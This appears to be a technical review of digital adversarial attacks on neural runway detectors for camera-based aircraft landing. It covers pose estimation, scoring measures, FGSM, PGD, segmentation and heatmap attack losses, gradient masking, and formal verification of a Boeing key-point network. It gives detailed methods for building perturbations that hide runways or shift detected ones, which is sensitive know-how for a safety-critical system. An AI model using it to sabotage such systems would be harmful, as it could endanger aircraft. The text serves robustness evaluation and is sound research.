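# Digital adversarial attacks on neural runway detectors tested with synthetic approach images

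## Runway detection from a camera, and what a digital attack changes

A runway detector is a neural network that locates a runway in the image from a camera on an approaching aircraft. Software then uses that location to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. Aircraft can already get this information from the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides them by radio from equipment at the airport, or from satellite navigation, which works almost anywhere. But many runways have no ILS, and jamming or an outage can cut off the satellite signal. Landing by camera needs no ILS equipment and, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out, does not rely directly on satellites.

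A small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixel values can make a neural network's output wrong, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A digital perturbation is a change to the numbers the network receives, rather than to the scene itself, as paint on the tarmac would be. A digital attack is a search for a digital perturbation that causes an error.

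### From image to position

Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, flew a camera-based landing system in Florida in 2021 with researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration present. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A forward-facing camera takes six images a second at 3000 by 4096 pixels. A detector network draws a tight box around any runway in view, and a tracker, which is ordinary software, links the boxes from one frame to the next. Once the system has locked on to a runway, it enlarges the box to three times its size, cuts out that part of the image and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels.

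An extractor network turns this crop into six numbers. Two give the vanishing point, where the sidelines of the runway would meet if extended. Three are angles that describe how the runway lies in the image, and the last is the distance in pixels to the threshold, the line where the runway begins. Six are enough because an aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for rotation. A formula converts the numbers into a pose, using the runway's width from a database because a small runway nearby can look the same as a large one far away in a single image. A filter then smooths the result over time.

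Balduzzi and colleagues decided against the obvious alternative of having the network find only the four corners of the runway. Trees or weather can hide a corner, and the near corners leave the picture once the aircraft has crossed the threshold. Small errors in corner position also cause large errors in the altitude estimate, because they change the angle between the sidelines, on which the estimate depends.

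Several later systems still use the corners. They rely on a standard calculation called perspective-n-point. Given the surveyed positions of the corners on the ground, the software can compute where they should appear in the image for any candidate pose. It looks for the pose that minimises the sum of squared distances between those projected corners and the ones the network found. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn that the estimated pose becomes sensitive to small errors in the image at low altitude.

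In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) ran a corner-finding network and a solver on 1,000 approach images. The median position error was about 70 metres (2.2 per cent in relative terms) with the true corners as input, and about 201 metres (5.9 per cent) with the network's corners. Nobody had attacked these images, so ordinary prediction errors nearly tripled the median error.

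### What the network outputs, and how it fails

Runway detectors produce three main forms of output, the most common being a box with a confidence score. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes the network's output as a list of candidates, each with four coordinates and an estimated probability that the box contains an object. Downstream software has to choose among them. Theau and Ducoffe take the candidate with the highest score, provided it reaches 0.25. A perturbation can therefore make a runway disappear without moving any box, by pushing every score below the threshold. It can also create a false runway by lifting a wrong candidate to the top of the list. False runways also occur without an attacker. On one of Daedalean's flights, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

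A segmentation network outputs a mask, which labels every pixel as runway or background. *LARD 2.0* (2026) mentions landing systems that combine detectors and segmentation with geometric calculations to obtain a pose. A mask can fail in patches, and a patch missing from one edge of the runway may involve few pixels but still tilt a line that the software fits to that edge.

The remaining form is the key-point heatmap, a coarse grid of activations for each corner. Valentin and colleagues turn the grid into coordinates by exponentiating the activations, scaling them to sum to one, and using them as weights in an average over all grid positions. This gives finer positions than the grid, but it also means every cell affects the result. If a perturbation moves a tenth of the weight to cells half an image width away, the estimated corner shifts by a twentieth of the image width, about six pixels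 in a 128-pixel crop, even if the heatmap's peak stays where it was.

Balduzzi and colleagues rated how dangerous these failures are for two uses of the system. When the system only advises a pilot, a missed runway is a minor failure because the pilot can land by eye, but wrong guidance without a warning is major. When the aircraft lands itself, undetected loss of runway detection is still minor if there is another way to land, but undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic because it can steer the aircraft into the ground. By this analysis, an attack that hides the runway is less dangerous than one that shifts the detected runway to a plausible but slightly wrong position, although attacks that hide the runway are the easiest to count.

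Some landing systems include a check for that case. Four corners supply eight numbers and the pose requires six, which leaves two to test whether the corners fit the known shape of the runway. Valentin and colleagues built such a test by adapting one from satellite navigation. It can detect a single misplaced corner, but not four corners that have moved together to where they would appear from another position, because those corners still fit a possible pose. Daedalean's six numbers leave none for such a test, and its system relies partly on the disagreement between four copies of the extractor network, trained from different starting points.

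The tracker also offers protection, though more against accidental misses than against attacks. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the chance of losing a runway during five minutes of tracking when the network misses it in one frame out of ten. The chance is 0.016 if the tracker gives up after five misses in a row, and about 0.00000016 if it gives up after ten. For simplicity, they assume that misses in successive frames are independent, which would not hold if an attacker could alter every frame.

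### Scoring a detector

To score a box, one compares it with the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = overlap ÷ (area of box A + area of box B − overlap)

The denominator subtracts the overlap once because the sum of the two areas counts it twice. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a predicted box of area 6, a true box of area 9 and an overlap of 1. Together the boxes cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

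Many studies accept a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5. For distant runways, that shift is only a few pixels. In the 256-by-256 images that Cohen and colleagues used, the smallest runway boxes covered about 70 pixels. If such a box is 7 pixels wide and 10 high, a prediction shifted sideways by two and a half pixels fails.

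The slip may not matter to the aircraft. If Daedalean's enlarged crop is three times as wide as the box, the box can slide by its full width, reducing the IoU to zero, and the runway will still lie inside the crop. The extractor network might cope, since its training included randomly shifted crops. Conversely, the corners predicted inside a box can be inaccurate even when its IoU is excellent. The natural measure for these key points is the distance in pixels between each predicted corner and the true one.

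Across a set of images, a detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of real runways that it finds. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold is lowered. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes or over several IoU thresholds, often from 0.5 to 0.95. Detection rate is the share of runway images in which the network finds the runway at one fixed confidence threshold, and it means little unless readers know whether a badly placed box counts.

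AP depends on the order of the scores, so an attack that lowers every score by the same amount can reduce the detection rate to zero without changing AP.

All of these measures need images in which the runway's location is known. Most studies use computer-rendered images because, as *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) explains, images from real flights are hard to obtain with their position data, whereas a renderer can label the runway's corners automatically.

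### How large a change

In this report, ε is the size of a digital perturbation, meaning the most that any single pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, consider every image within ε of the original, for ε up to 0.002.

Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.0039. Multiplying ε by 255 converts it to grey levels. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, 0.002 is about half, and 0.03 is between seven and eight. These changes are small, but ε limits only how far each value can move, and an attacker can change all of them. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Random noise pushes the output in both directions, so its effects largely cancel out, while an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up.

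A perturbation of ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of an 8-bit level, so saving the perturbed image in an ordinary 8-bit format rounds each value to the nearest whole level and restores the original image exactly. The perturbation can exist only after the software has converted the image to decimal numbers. Results at this ε are still informative about the network, but no 8-bit camera could deliver the perturbed images.

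### What the attacker knows and can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker either uses only the network's outputs or computes a perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target network.

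Whether the white-box attacker does better depends on the search. Theau and Ducoffe tried both a gradient attack and random guessing on their landing pipeline, varying the camera's roll and the image's contrast instead of individual pixels. For the gradient attack, they had to replace the usual position solver with one that gradients can pass through. Even then, it often found smaller errors than random guessing did. This result does not carry over to pixel attacks, which search over 196,608 quantities instead of one or two, but it does mean that when a gradient attack fails, the attack itself may be at fault.

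Editing pixels also requires access to the image after it leaves the sensor, whether in the link to the computer, in memory or in the software. To tailor a new perturbation to each frame of a system like Daedalean's, the attacker would have about 170 milliseconds to compute it. An intruder with that much access could instead replay an old video or overwrite the position estimate, but a faint perturbation would be harder to notice. Daedalean's design checks brightness, contrast and sharpness, and shows the pilot a thumbnail of the runway it has found. A change of one or two grey levels would probably get past both the checks and the pilot. Someone already inside the system could conceivably carry out this attack, but a person standing near the airport could not, and a digital test on stored images gives no evidence that they could. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based)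 autonomous systems*, treat physical attacks, such as stickers on traffic signs, as a separate class, and caution that digital-only tests seldom expose the weaknesses of a complete autonomous system.

The better reason to run digital attacks is to measure the network's worst-case performance. Developers have all the access they need to their own software, and some also train on the attacked images. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), for example, fine-tunes a runway network on pairs of clean and attacked images. If no change within ε can move the box too far, then camera noise within ε can't either. A successful attack, however, shows only that one harmful pattern exists among an enormous number of harmless ones, and random noise may practically never produce it. On a real approach, haze, glare or a banked turn also changes many pixels by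 far more than the few levels that ε allows. For that reason, Theau and Ducoffe would rather validate landing systems against camera rotation and changes of light than against pixel noise.

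## How white-box attacks are computed against boxes, masks and key points

A white-box attack on a neural network uses the same calculation as training. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed, extends backpropagation to the image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. Researchers developed most of the attacks below on classifiers, which are networks that give a whole image one label. To use these attacks on a runway detector, an attacker mainly has to choose a different loss.

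### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original image, L is the loss and ∇L(x) is its gradient, with one number for each pixel value. The sign function replaces each number with +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 if darkening it does. Every value with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by exactly ε, however little it affects the loss by itself. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, no other perturbation that changes each value by at most ε could raise it further.

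Goodfellow and colleagues attribute FGSM's strength to the number of inputs it changes. If an output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, FGSM shifts the output by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε.

An illustration with invented gradients shows the scale. Suppose that a detector gives the runway in a 256-by-256 colour image, with its 196,608 values, a confidence logit of 2.2. The logit is the raw score that the network turns into a probability, by the formula 1/(1 + e^−logit), and 2.2 corresponds to 0.90. Suppose also that the gradient of the logit has a mean absolute value of 0.005, so that changing one typical pixel value by a full grey level moves the logit by only 0.00002. With ε = 1/255, or one grey level, FGSM moves it by

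196,608 × 0.005 × 1/255 ≈ 3.86

The logit falls from 2.2 to −1.66, and the probability from 0.90 to 0.16. With Theau and Ducoffe's threshold of 0.25, the detector would no longer report this runway. An ε of about 0.86 grey levels would be enough to cause this.

If every value still moves by one grey level but in a random direction, most of the effects on the logit cancel out. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values, and that square root is about 443 here. If all the gradients are the same size, the logit moves by about 443 × 0.005 × 1/255, or 0.009. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 443 grey levels to match FGSM, but an 8-bit image has only 256. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap when training networks on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM images, and one trained with random noise of the form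 ±ε still misclassified 86.2 per cent. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

The illustration assumes that the network is locally linear, so the gradient stays the same over the whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, reporting that networks are markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from 1,000 test images to their attacked versions and found that the logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, because the logit can change nearly linearly overall even when the path crosses many short linear pieces. The figure of 3.86 is therefore a guide to scale, not a prediction for any real detector. Attacks this small do exist at realistic image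 sizes, though. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a classifier with 268,203 inputs, mislabel images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

### Many small steps

FGSM uses a gradient computed at the original image, and that gradient may be wrong by the end of the step. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one:

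x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The clip function sets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. It also keeps pixels within the valid image range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels, which gives ten steps for ε = 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, but usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. Take ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and follow one pixel value that was 0.500 in the original image and has reached 0.525. One iteration then goes as follows:

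1. The attacker runs the network on the current image and computes the loss.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for all 196,608 values.
3. Each value moves by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. If this pixel's gradient is positive, the pixel goes from 0.525 to 0.535.
4. The attack clips each value to within ε of the original. The allowed range here is 0.470 to 0.530, so the pixel ends at 0.530.
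5. The attack clips every value to between 0 and 1. This makes no difference to a mid-grey pixel, but it can stop a white runway marking from becoming any brighter.

The next iteration starts from the altered image. If the gradient has changed sign, the pixel moves back to 0.520. If the network were exactly linear, the signs would never change, and PGD with enough steps would produce the same image as FGSM.

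Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 50,000 photographs. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest perturbations, but raising ε to as much as 32 grey levels reduced it little further. BIM, which takes extra steps, fooled the network more often than FGSM at every perturbation size below about 48 levels.

The number of steps needed is less clear. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached similar values each time, although the perturbations were far apart. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better than PGD. However, their networks classified digits and tiny photographs, and attacks on masks need many more steps.

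### Attacks that minimise the change

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the perturbation limit ε and try to maximize the model's error within it. Other attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, and they measure the size of that change in different ways. Researchers at Lancaster University later ran several of these smallest-change attacks on LARD images.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack that minimises the L2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attack treats the boundary between two labels as flat and moves the image to the nearest point on it. If f is the score that separates the labels and w is its gradient, the step is −f × w / ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the L2 size of w. Since the real boundary curves, the attack recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the label changes. The changes it found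 were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on small images and about a tenth on large photographs. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so on a runway detector it would measure how small a change makes the detector miss the runway, but not how far the box could move.

Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation and f is positive until the network outputs the wrong label the attacker wants. They search for the smallest constant c that works. They tested seven choices of f, and the best ones compare logits, for example by subtracting the wanted label's logit from the highest of the others. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, did worst, producing perturbations about three times as large as the best function did.

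*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which is designed to change as few inputs as possible. It computes how each input affects each output, changes the inputs that most raise the wrong label's score relative to the others, and repeats. On handwritten digits it succeeded 97 per cent of the time while changing about 4 per cent of the inputs. Approach images are harder to attack this way because a common version of JSMA compares inputs in pairs, and an image with 196,608 values has about 19 billion pairs.

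*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSAH, which uses no labels and instead changes the network's internal features, the numbers in its later layers that summarise an image. It makes the altered image's features less similar to the original's and more similar to those of the image in the batch whose features least resemble them. It also penalises changes to the image's low-frequency content. With the paper's simple wavelet, this content is the average of each two-by-two block of pixels, so the penalty favours changes that cancel out within a block. Halving the image's resolution by averaging those blocks would therefore largely erase the attack. The attack may also be weaker on runway images, because if every image in the batch shows a runway, it pulls the features towards those of another runway.

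None of these attacks has a built-in limit ε. JSMA may turn a few pixels from black to white, and DeepFool may concentrate its change where the gradient is steep. If a result for one of them is reported with an ε, the experimenter added that limit.

### Boxes: the loss sets the failure

A detector's training loss adds up penalties for confidence, box position and class, and an attacker can use just one of them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make objects vanish, invent objects, change their labels or shift their boxes. Changing labels matters little for a detector whose only class is "runway", but the other three kinds of attack still apply.

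To make the detector miss the runway, the attacker raises the confidence penalty. For a candidate box that contains the runway, this penalty is −log(o), where o is the predicted confidence, so raising it lowers o. Detectors usually place several candidates on the same object, and non-maximum suppression then keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it. If the attack lowered only the best candidate's confidence, the next best would take its place, so the loss has to include every candidate on the runway.

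The same penalty can create false runways. For a candidate that covers only background, the penalty is −log(1 − o), so raising it increases o. Some attacks also shrink the false boxes until they no longer overlap, so that non-maximum suppression deletes none of them. If a landing system uses only the highest-scoring box, the attacker needs just one false box that scores higher than the runway's.

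The attacker displaces the box by raising the position penalty. A common version, smooth L1, treats the centre, width and height of the box separately. If a coordinate is off by z, the penalty is 0.5z² when |z| is below 1 and |z| − 0.5 otherwise. Its slope has the same sign as z, so at first the attack pushes the box further in the direction it was already wrong. If a coordinate is exactly right, the slope is zero and gives FGSM no direction for the attack. A random start, as in PGD, usually removes that problem.

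To control where the box goes, rather than only raise the error, the attacker sets a false box as the target and minimises the distance to it. Winter and colleagues give a general form for such targeted attacks, which maximises the loss for the true answer minus the loss for the false one. The displaced box must also keep a high confidence, or the software will discard it. An attack on the detector's whole training loss lowers the runway's confidence while moving the box, so its successes may mostly be vanished runways, which Balduzzi and colleagues consider the less dangerous failure.

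A loss can also target the shape of the predicted box. Dai (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, added a term to BIM and PGD that stretches the box's longer sides and shrinks its shorter ones. In the best result against YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, two widely used detectors, the term cut accuracy on attacked aerial and satellite images by 74 per cent, from 3.08 to 0.8 per cent, but the attack without the term had already reduced accuracy to near zero.

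### Masks: pixels that are already wrong

The usual loss for a segmentation network is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. If p is the probability that the network gives a pixel's true label, the pixel's cross-entropy is −log(p), and its slope with respect to the true label's logit has size 1 − p. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.05 has a slope of size 0.95, while a correct, confident pixel with p = 0.95 has a slope of size 0.05. Other things being equal, the misclassified pixel influences the direction of the attack 19 times as much, even though lowering its p further achieves nothing because the mask at that pixel has already changed.

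Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, deal with this by weighting the two groups of pixels differently:

loss = (1 − λ) × (sum over correct pixels) + λ × (sum over wrong pixels)

both divided by the number of pixels. The weight λ starts at 0 and rises according to λ = (t − 1)/2T, where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, the first step counts only correct pixels. By step 11 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and by step 20 they are almost equal. Keeping λ at zero throughout works badly because some of the wrong pixels become right again once the attack ignores them.

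*CosPGD* (Agnihotri and Keuper, 2023) replaces the split between right and wrong pixels with a sliding scale. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's prediction and the true answer, both written as lists of numbers. The weight is near 1 when the prediction is close to the truth and small when it is far from it. In tests on photographs of everyday objects, CosPGD damaged masks more than SegPGD did. However, the two attacks also used different step sizes, 0.01 for SegPGD and 0.15 for CosPGD, both with ε = 0.03. A step of 0.15 is so large that clipping always sends each pixel to one end of its allowed range. Agnihotri and Keuper examined the step size separately, but the main comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting.

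Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, found that attacking pixels the network classifies with very high confidence has almost no effect. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, then raises that threshold so that the damage spreads to more stable ones. The vulnerable pixels tend to lie along object boundaries, so an attack on a runway mask could tilt a fitted edge line well before it erased the runway.

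A distant runway fills very little of the image. The smallest runway boxes in the images of Cohen and colleagues cover about 70 of 65,536 pixels, or 0.1 per cent. If the attacker averages the loss over the whole image, nearly all of it comes from the background, and the attack may make the detector mark grass as runway instead of missing the real runway. To hide the runway, the attacker should include only runway pixels in the loss.

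### Key points: moving the peak

When software takes the highest cell of a heatmap as the corner, the network is in effect a classifier. A 64 by 64 heatmap is equivalent to 4,096 labels, so Carlini and Wagner's loss applies directly. The attacker picks a false cell and minimises the gap between the highest activation elsewhere and the activation in that cell. Once the false cell is highest, the software takes it as the corner. If the network's peak is smooth, neighbouring cells are already nearly as high, so a small displacement needs less change than a large one. On a 256-pixel image, each cell is four pixels wide.

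Networks such as Valentin and colleagues' take a weighted average of all the cell positions instead. The attacker can then minimise the distance between this average and a chosen false position. Raising one cell's activation moves the average at a rate equal to the cell's weight times its distance from the current average. A distant cell with almost no weight therefore has little effect at first, but its weight grows exponentially as its activation rises.

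For example, suppose that the true corner has a weight of 0.9 and a distant cell has 0.001. With averaging, raising the distant cell's activation by 4.7 gives it a tenth of the total weight and pulls the predicted corner a tenth of the way towards it. If the detector picks the peak instead, the prediction doesn't move towards that cell until its activation has risen by 6.8, when it becomes the highest and the prediction jumps all the way to it.

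CosPGD also works on outputs other than labels, and Agnihotri and Keuper tested it on networks that estimate motion and depth. It would need changes to work on heatmaps, because each cell holds a single number and the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1, so every cell would get the same weight. Treating each corner's whole heatmap as one vector would avoid this, but the attack would then weight whole corners rather than cells.

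### When a failed attack means little

A failed attack shows only that the search found no harmful perturbation. The network may be robust, or the attack may have run for too few steps, used the wrong loss or relied on useless gradients.

Defensive distillation is an example of the last kind. Developers train one network with its logits divided by a constant, then train a second network in the same way to reproduce the first one's probabilities. In early tests, this appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then broke distilled networks on every image they tried. A network trained with its logits divided by a constant tends to learn larger logits to compensate. When the division is removed for normal use, the probabilities lie so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients can round to zero. Harmful perturbations still exist, but an attack that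 uses the probabilities then has no gradient to follow towards them. Attacks that use the logits avoid this problem. Carlini and Wagner also found that perturbations computed on an unprotected network fooled the distilled one, which shows that distillation had only hidden the gradients.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can arise unintentionally. Gu and colleagues note that training against a single-step attack such as FGSM can produce a classifier that resists only single-step attacks. Rounding the input to fewer grey levels also masks gradients, because the rounded value stays constant when the input changes slightly and then jumps.

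An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence the attacker knows about. Against rounding, the attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent. To pass the corner-consistency test of Valentin and colleagues, an attacker could shift all four corners to where they would appear from a single false viewpoint. Attacking the corners one at a time would probably trigger the test, so testing only with that attack would make the system look safer than it is.

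In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity used a stronger evaluation to re-test segmentation networks that earlier studies had reported as robust. They ran ten attacks on each image at ε = 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. The attacks included SEA, a set of four adaptive attacks with different losses, and two attacks of their own. For networks trained on equal shares of clean and attacked images, pixel accuracy fell from around 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Networks trained only on attacked images kept 39 to 70 per cent, but on one of the two image sets the figure fell to between 8 and 9 per cent when background was excluded. If a runway mask is mostly background, a high pixel score could hide the same weakness. Small objects were often easier to attack than large ones, and no single attack was the best against every network.

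Published results can show that an attack was poorly optimized. Every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the best attack can't become weaker as ε grows. If the success rate falls, the search missed the best perturbation. The same applies if PGD does worse than FGSM at the same ε, or if a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one. If accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps increases, the attack had not converged, and the last figure still overstates the network's robustness.

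## Boeing's key-point network under noise, brightness and contrast changes

A harmful perturbation may exist even when an attack fails to find one. A formal verifier can determine whether one exists, because its analysis covers every image within the allowed range at once. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues from Imperial College London and Boeing applied a verifier to a runway network that Boeing had built for a prototype landing system. They report proofs and counterexamples for 20 images, but ran no gradient attack such as PGD.

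### The network and the test

The network locates 16 key points: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings further along. Software shrinks the original images from 4000 by 3096 pixels to 112 by 112 and converts them to grey, so the network receives 12,544 numbers. It is a U-Net, a segmentation network that compresses the image into a coarse summary and then expands it, with side connections that carry fine detail past the compressed stage. The network has 75 layers, about 2 million trainable parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements. It produces one heatmap per key point, and software takes the highest-valued cell in each as the point's position. A perspective-n-point solver then computes the aircraft's pose from the 16 positions.

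Kouvaros and colleagues say the images were captured from the aircraft but not whether the aircraft was real or simulated. They also leave out the scale of the pixel values and the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

They tested three kinds of change. "White noise" lets every pixel change independently by up to ε. Despite the name, nothing about it is random, and the proof has to cover the worst pattern. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. (The published formula multiplies by a number from a range centred on zero, which would turn the image almost black. The range presumably describes the change from a factor of 1.)

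An image passes if all 16 key points stay in the same cells under every allowed change. The test compares them with the network's output on the unaltered image, not with the true position of the marking, so a network that always puts a corner in the wrong place can pass.

### How VENUS reaches a verdict

The verifier, VENUS, comes from Imperial. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for simple networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Most of the work is determining which case applies to each ReLU, because once every case is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear function that is easy to check.

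VENUS first computes the range of values each unit can take, working layer by layer from the range of each pixel to the heatmaps. A ReLU whose input can't be negative passes it on unchanged, and one whose input can't be positive always outputs zero, so both are stable. Only ReLUs whose input range includes both negative and positive values remain undecided.

At the output, the peak cell of each heatmap must keep a higher value than the other 12,543 cells, which makes 200,688 comparisons per image across 16 heatmaps. If the bounds show a positive gap in every comparison, VENUS has proved that the peaks do not move. Often they don't, because simple bounds assume that each input to a unit can reach its extreme independently of the others, and the resulting overestimate grows from layer to layer.

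VENUS then picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. This can settle other units too. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, a unit receives the output of one ReLU, between 0 and 2, minus the output of another, between 0 and 1. Its input lies between −1 and 2, so it is undecided. When the second ReLU is inactive, the input lies between 0 and 2, and the unit is stable. A later version of VENUS, described by Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, splits first on the unit that settles the most others.

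After a set amount of splitting, VENUS passes the unresolved cases to Gurobi, an off-the-shelf solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These are problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that an undecided ReLU has an input z between l and u, and an output x. Four inequalities describe it exactly, with a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

x ≥ 0

x ≥ z

x ≤ u × d

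x ≤ z − l × (1 − d)

When d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force x to equal z, and when d = 0, the first and third force x to be zero. The solver begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier but allows values of x that the real ReLU would not output. For instance, if l = −1, u = 2 and z = 0, x can be as large as 2/3, though the real ReLU outputs 0. If no key point can move even in this relaxed version, the solver needs no further search in that case. Otherwise it fixes some of the switches at 0 or 1 and solves again.

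If the solver rules out every case, the image is robust. If it finds a solution with all switches at 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample, a specific altered image that moves a key point, and serves the same purpose as an image produced by a successful white-box attack.

VENUS is a complete verifier, so with unlimited time it would always reach one of these two answers. Incomplete verifiers rely on approximate bounds and may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Complete verification can take a long time because n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is over a trillion for 40 ReLUs. Kouvaros and colleagues limited each run to three hours, so a timeout does not show whether the network is robust.

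VENUS needed an overhaul to handle the U-Net. It was designed for networks whose layers form a simple chain, but the U-Net also has side connections, and precise bounds for so many units take a long time to compute. The new version first computes fast, loose bounds and uses them to filter out the stable ReLUs before applying the slower methods.

### Results for 20 images

Kouvaros and colleagues drew the 20 images at random from their data set. The grey-level column in the table below is based on the assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1. For contrast, it gives the change to a white pixel, and darker pixels change less.

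| Change | Largest allowed | In grey levels | Proved robust | Broken | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | practically 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻³ | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
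| Contrast | ±0.005 | 1.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The network's most encouraging results are for the largest brightness and contrast changes. For 16 images, no uniform brightening or darkening of up to 13 grey levels moves any key point by even one cell, and for 18 images the same is true of contrast changes of up to 5 per cent. A camera's exposure could plausibly drift by that much. The sample is small, though. If one image in seven were fragile, a random sample of 20 would include no fragile images about one time in twenty, so even a row in which all 20 images pass is weak evidence about the rest of the data set.

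None of the brightness or contrast runs timed out, probably because only one number varies in each, whereas 12,544 numbers vary independently under white noise. Botoeva and colleagues found that dividing up the input range works well for networks with few inputs and poorly for those with many.

The noise results are much less informative than they look. The step from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ is a factor of 100,000, with no measurement in between, and the lower figure has almost no physical meaning. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000003 apart between 0.25 and 0.5, so adding 0.00000001 to a pixel in that range leaves it unchanged. A proof at 10⁻⁸ therefore covers changes too small to alter most mid-grey pixels, and it offers no practical assurance about sensor noise.

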